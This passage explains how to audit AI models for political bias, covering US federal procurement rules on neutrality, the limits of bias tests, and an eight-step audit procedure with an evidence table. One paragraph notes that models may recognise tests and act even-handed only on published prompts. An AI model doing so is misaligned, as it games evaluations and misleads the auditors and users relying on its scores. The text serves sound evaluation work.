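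The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan School of Information has called for similar openness about the values companies build into their models. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not complied with the order, the vendor must pay to decommission the model.

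The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into instructions for agencies. They must request at least four things from vendors:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test results
- resources that help people use the model properly
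- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies that want more assurance can ask for the results and methods of bias evaluations, and the memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. The memo sets no pass mark, does not apply to national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Individual agencies can set more specific requirements. Under the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, though a user may still ask for a particular perspective. Vendors must test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, recheck compliance at least once a year unless the government sets another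 schedule, and give notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If they don't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers on the same two principles in October 2026.

Tests like Anthropic's can show that a model breaks the Energy Department's rule if it repeatedly favours one side without being asked. They are less able to show that a model complies. If a model has no failures in 300 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of prompts of that kind, but this is weak evidence about other topics or longer conversations. A vendor could also choose a test that makes its model look good. Gemini 3.1 Pro's maker could cite the Post's results, and a competitor could cite Vetto's.

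The ban on intentional encoding is even harder to test from outside, because the same answers could result from a deliberate decision or from a political leaning that the model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. Evidence about intent has to come from documents such as training specifications and system prompts. None of these rules requires a model to have no view. A model with a strong internal leaning that never affected its default answers would satisfy the Energy Department's rule on neutrality.

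Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Pairs of opposing political requests are easy to spot, and Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so later models may encounter them in training. Auditors should therefore keep some prompts private and compare results on the private and published sets. They can also use requests from real conversations, as OpenAI did. If a model is even-handed only on the published prompts, its score does not measure how it treats users.

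### How to run and report an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours abolishing inheritance tax. The following procedure combines the checks from this and earlier sections.

1. Write down the claim before testing, including who or what is supposed to hold the view. For an app, test the app itself with its usual system prompt, search and memory. For a model, record the exact version, date and settings.
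2. Decide what would count as neutral, and choose the questions accordingly. Include settled questions and questions that don't involve opinion, to see how lopsided the model's answers are when no view is at stake.
3. Run a small pilot with several wordings, repeats and judges, and spend most of the budget on whichever causes the most variation.
4. Start a new conversation for every answer. Repeat each exact input, reverse the statement, change the order of any options, and keep refusals and neutral answers in the results.
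5. Collect essays, advice and other ordinary work as well as direct answers. Measure equal help for both sides separately from the side the model takes itself.
6. Use judges from at least two developers, and hide from them which condition each answer comes from. Have people check a random sample as well as the cases in which the judges disagree.
7. Vary the user's stated politics and the arguments in the prompt independently, with unrelated text as a control.
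8. Publish the distribution of answers for each question before any average, together with the prompts and the unedited answers. Hold back some prompts for later audits.

The results should determine how strong a claim the auditor makes. Each claim in the table needs the evidence in its own row and in the rows above. The figures in the example sentences are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Model sentence |
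|---|---|---|
| Agreed in x% of samples on this wording | Repeated complete answers to one exact input | "On 3 December 2026, model M agreed in 70 of 100 answers to this wording, disagreed in 18 and took no side in 12." |
| Leans this way however people ask | Many wordings with the same meaning, reversed statements, and an interval that allows for variation between wordings | "Across 20 wordings, M agreed in 68% of answers (95% interval 59% to 77%), and it leaned the same way when we reversed the statement." |
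| Takes this side in ordinary work | Tasks that don't request a side, and judges whose accuracy people have checked | "M proposed abolition in 64 of 100 draft budgets and proposed keeping the tax in 15." |
| Responds to reasons more than to the user's identity | Separate tests of arguments, stated identity and unrelated text | "A new revenue estimate changed M's rate of agreement by 25 points. Stating the user's party changed it by 3." |
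| Acts as if it favours abolition | A preference inferred from some choices that predicts others, and does so better than habits such as picking the first option | "A ranking that we inferred from half of M's choices predicted 85% of its decisions in new tasks. Option order predicted 54%." |
| Holds this view | A named holder and a stated account of belief. If that account requires an internal state, evidence that the model uses one | "If belief is whatever best explains behaviour, M's default assistant favours abolishing inheritance tax. We did not test for an internal state." |
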